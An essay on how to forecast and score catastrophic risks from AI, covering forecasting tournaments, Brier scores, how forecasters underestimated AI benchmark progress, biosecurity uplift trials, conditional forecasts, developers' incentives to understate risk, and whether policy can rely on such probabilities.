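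Outsiders can also check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About a fifth of the events to which a forecaster gives 20 percent should happen. Calibration isn't enough by itself. Suppose criminals use two of ten new models in serious attacks. A forecaster who gave every model 20 percent is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which models are more dangerous. Her Brier score, on which lower is better, is 0.16. A forecaster who gave 80 percent to those two models and 5 percent to the other eight scores 0.01.

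An assessor who picks her own questions can improve her record by avoiding the hard ones. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examines a contest in which anyone who skipped a question received the average score of the people who had answered it under the same conditions. Forecasters therefore had reason to skip a question only if they expected to do worse than average. AI developers choose which risks to quantify, so an outside body would have to set at least some of the questions.

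### What the forecasting tournaments found

Most of what psychologists know about good forecasting comes from tournaments. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes these as competitions on equal terms that show who estimates probabilities most accurately, and on which topics. The largest began in 2011, when a research agency of the US intelligence services invited five university-based groups to forecast world events. The group led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won.

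*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the tournament's first two years, which covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. The tournament had 2,246 participants at the start of the first year and 1,648 at the start of the second, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers assigned them at random to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. In the second year, the researchers put 60 of the best performers from the first year into five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

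The researchers counted the squared error for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. Halving their second-year figures to match Ana's and Ben's gives this table, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
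| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Someone who says 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25, and untrained people working alone did only slightly better than that in the first week. The superforecasters did about as well in the first week as those people did in the last. Some of the superforecasters' advantage came from working with one another, but luck can't explain it. Lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average the next year, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the superforecasters did not, two years running.

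Training had a smaller effect, but Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that a module lasting less than an hour still improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of four years.

Atanasov and colleagues studied how people revised more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. The least skilled tended to re-enter their old number or to make rare, large changes. People who made small changes were more accurate because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so an assessor who discovers that her first estimate was far off should still make a large change at once. A developer that publishes only "low" or "moderate" ratings can't make small changes.

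Combining forecasts helps too. If one analyst says 10 percent and another says 50, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53. Their average forecast of 30 percent has a squared error of 0.49. By this measure, the average forecast never does worse than the forecasters do on average. It can do worse than the best of them, so it matters which forecasters are included. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared professional human forecasters with AI forecasting systems. A team of the ten best systems finished in a statistical tie with the professionals, while a team of all 274 did clearly worse.

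### Catastrophes leave too few events to score

Questions in the first two years of the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year. Nobody can build up a comparable record on catastrophes. Suppose the true probability of some catastrophe is 1 percent a year, and Ana forecasts 1 percent while Ben forecasts 0.1 percent. Ben scores slightly better in every year without a catastrophe, and there is an 82 percent chance that the next 20 years will all pass without one. So he will probably look like the better forecaster for two decades, even though he understates the risk tenfold. A different scoring rule wouldn't help, because any proper rule gives the lower forecast a better score when nothing happens.

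People who forecast ordinary events well might also be better judges of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute had a chance to test this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster at 1 percent.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so the short-term record gives no reason to prefer either the 1 percent or the 6 percent estimate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current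 trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen.

### How forecasts about AI fared

The same forecasters underestimated progress in AI. On four questions about AI benchmarks or the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent.

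Both groups far overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that such machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored a later set of forecasts, including his own. Todd (2026) concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

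In 2025 Todd joined FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. His forecast for 2026 was higher than most of the panel's, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

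| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
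| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

The worst misses were in mathematics. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem of that kind in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave 7 percent by the end of 2027.

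Todd graded himself on questions he remembered or happened to have answered, and he gives few probabilities that anyone could use to calculate Brier scores. His conclusion about direction is still hard to dispute, because FRI reached the same one using questions it had set in 2022.

It's less clear what the misses show about the forecasters' methods. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts attribute them to one large piece of bad luck. AI abilities rise together, so someone who underestimated the general pace would miss on every benchmark. If the four AI questions had been independent, the superforecasters' 2022 probabilities would have implied about a one in 32,000 chance of all four results occurring. If the questions were perfectly correlated, the chance could have been as high as 2.3 percent.

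Bad luck becomes a less plausible explanation each time forecasters see how fast AI is progressing, revise their forecasts and still guess too low. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

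Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as tiny, though on a typical curve it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Superforecasters usually start from historical rates and adjust a little, which may make them especially prone to the first mistake.

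Forecasters who correct for these errors can make the opposite one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring of 2026, Todd estimated that Mythos Preview would manage tasks of about six hours at 80 percent reliability, nearly twice what METR later measured. He had named this measurement in advance as a key sign of acceleration, so readers could count the lower figure as evidence against acceleration.

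Long-range forecasts need more detailed grading. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much computation human-level AI would require and when developers could afford it. Her central date fell in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that date about twenty years too late, although most of the disputed premises held up, including that growing computation would drive progress. Because Cotra had published her inputs, reviewers could later compare each one with real data.

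### Virology tests and laboratory work

Forecasts of test scores are easier to grade than forecasts of harm, and the two can be wrong in opposite directions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's estimate as 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

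Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

By their own figures, the experts should then have raised their estimates to about 1.5 percent. FRI didn't report asking them again, but some months later it surveyed 77 other forecasters about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, and their median was 0.3 percent. These were different people, so the comparison can't show that anyone failed to update. It does suggest that forecasters can respond to a result differently from how they said they would. A model passing the test may have seemed less alarming once it had happened and no epidemic had followed.

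The later survey accompanied a laboratory trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the results with forecasts made beforehand:

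| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Those percentages correspond to about five people without AI and four with it, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. It is still strong evidence against an improvement from 12 to 27 percent, but it provides little evidence about the more capable models that followed.

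Forecasters thus underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test and overestimated how much AI would help a novice in the laboratory. Both errors make sense if the ability to answer questions about laboratory work is a smaller part of the ability to do it than they assumed. An assessor who has learned from past benchmark results to expect high scores early should therefore not raise her estimates of harm by the same proportion.

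### Forecasting precursors

The Active Site trial is an example of a precursor, something that lies on the route to a catastrophe but that researchers can observe much sooner or more often. Heron's developer could forecast attacks that cost at least $100,000, which might happen every month, as well as the rarer attacks that cost $10 million.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median estimate would rise from 0.3 percent to 0.7 percent. If half the novices succeeded, it would rise to 1.3 percent. Readers can compare these figures with forecasters' estimates after the next trial. Of the 65 people who answered again after the first trial, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left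 it unchanged and nine raised it.

Choosing precursors in advance can also make a long-running disagreement more productive. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the other at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

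A good record on precursors supports only part of a forecast of catastrophe. If *C* is the precursor and *H* the harm, then:

P(H) = P(H | C) × P(C) + P(H | not C) × P(not C)

Scores on precursors test how well an assessor estimates P(C), but not P(H | C), her estimate of how often the precursor leads to the harm, which may be more doubtful. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation, and suggest comparing each trial's result with the risk model's prediction before entering the result into the model.

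### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If companies heed a warning, the attack it predicted may never happen, and a scoring rule then penalises the forecaster who gave the warning. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, Ana would score 0.36 for having put the chance of an attack at 60 percent, while Ben would score 0.01 for having put it at 10 percent.

She can avoid this by making separate forecasts for different responses, such as 60 percent if most companies take over 30 days to install security updates and 15 percent if most take less than a week. If companies respond to her warning by updating within a week, outsiders score the 15 percent forecast. FRI's biological study used forecasts like these. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but at 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models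 against jailbreaks and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* set a similar condition, giving roughly even odds that AI would be able to automate all AI research before 2028 if regulation and other constraints mostly did not get in the way. It also described interruptions as quite likely, because serious incidents would push decision-makers to act. Without the condition, a slowdown caused by new laws would look like evidence that the forecast was wrong about the technology.

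Nobody can score a forecast of what would follow a response that was never made. Ana's 60 percent could be far too high, and no one would find out unless she made many such forecasts and people failed to act on some of the warnings.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead readers about causes. Suppose developers restrict only the models they think are dangerous. A dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of contributing to a serious attack without restrictions and an 8 percent chance with them, while a harmless model has a 1 percent chance. A forecaster would be right to give 8 percent if the developer restricts the model and 1 percent if it doesn't, but a careless reader would conclude that restrictions cause attacks. To estimate the effect of restrictions, the forecaster has to compare both policies for the same model, given the same evidence about how dangerous it is. Astral Codex Ten suggests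 that AI forecasters could approximate this by holding many other variables fixed. But FRI found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### Disputed resolutions and shaded numbers

Forecasters can agree on what happened and still disagree about how to score it. Todd notes that formal validation of the Millennium Prize solution may take several years. A question about whether AI would *solve* such a problem in 2026 resolves as yes, but one about whether a prize committee would *accept* the solution that year would probably resolve as no.

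When an event is hard to define, question writers sometimes name a judge to decide whether it has happened. One question in FRI's 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. FRI's expert panel settles a similar question by a vote of its own members. Naming a judge makes the resolution clear, but forecasters then have to predict what the judge will say, which may differ from what they think is true.

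In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) misreported the answers to one of its survey questions. It had asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress by 2030 had been "rapid", and the average expert's answer was 23 percent. FRI presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. FRI changed the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The forecasts stayed the same, so the change corrected a reporting error and did not reflect a change in anyone's beliefs.

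A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in forecasters who care more about their score than about the forecast's other effects. Suppose Heron's developer believes the risk is 9 percent. If it publishes 4 percent, its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0025, the square of the five-point difference, but Heron's rating falls from "moderate" to "low" and the network-security features go back on general sale. When probabilities are low, almost any commercial interest will outweigh the penalty for understating the risk.

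Jackson and colleagues expect commercial and geopolitical incentives to push AI developers to understate their systems' risks. Participants in their workshop also thought that fear of legal liability could make companies suppress information, and suggested protecting companies that disclose a risk in good faith before they have fixed it. A developer could reduce suspicion of its official forecast by having an auditor collect anonymous forecasts from its staff and publish the median beside it.

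### Should policy rely on these probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from an asteroid, but extinction caused by AI has no comparable set of past cases and no established theory. Estimates of it therefore rest on personal judgement, which looks more rigorous than it is when expressed as a number. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that nobody can measure forecasters' skill at predicting such rare events. They recommended policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates.

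Much of the evidence supports them. The two groups' estimates in FRI's project differed by a factor of more than 160, and the 2022 tournament found no link between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that no one can validate a model of catastrophe without outcomes to compare it with, and the purpose of the model is to avoid those outcomes.

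Governments can't avoid taking a view of the risk. A government that declines to require the screening of DNA orders is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost. A stated probability would at least let others challenge that assumption, but the need to take a view doesn't make the probability any more reliable.

A better reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendation needs numbers, because checking whether a policy is worthwhile across a range of estimates requires a range. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasters put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 between 0.005 percent and 1 percent. If such an outbreak would cause $1 trillion of damage and safeguards would cut the risk by two-thirds, about the reduction that experts expected in FRI's biological study, the safeguards would be worth between $33 million and $6.7 billion a year.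 A government could adopt them at $20 million a year without deciding which forecasters were right, but at $1 billion a year the decision would depend on the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

Policymakers may also be able to make some decisions without an accurate probability. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same measures in the same order. Policymakers can use that ranking to decide which measures to take first, but not how much to spend on them.

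Their argument was about extinction, and it has much less force against forecasts that outsiders can score within a year or two, such as the result of the next laboratory trial. Such forecasts have a poor record on benchmarks, but they have tended to predict progress later than it came, and knowing this helps a government decide when to have safeguards ready. If its advisers expect AI to pass a test of some dangerous capability in 2030, it should plan for the possibility that a model will pass much sooner. It should also pay for trials of what people can do with that model, because the test score alone won't show how much the danger has grown.
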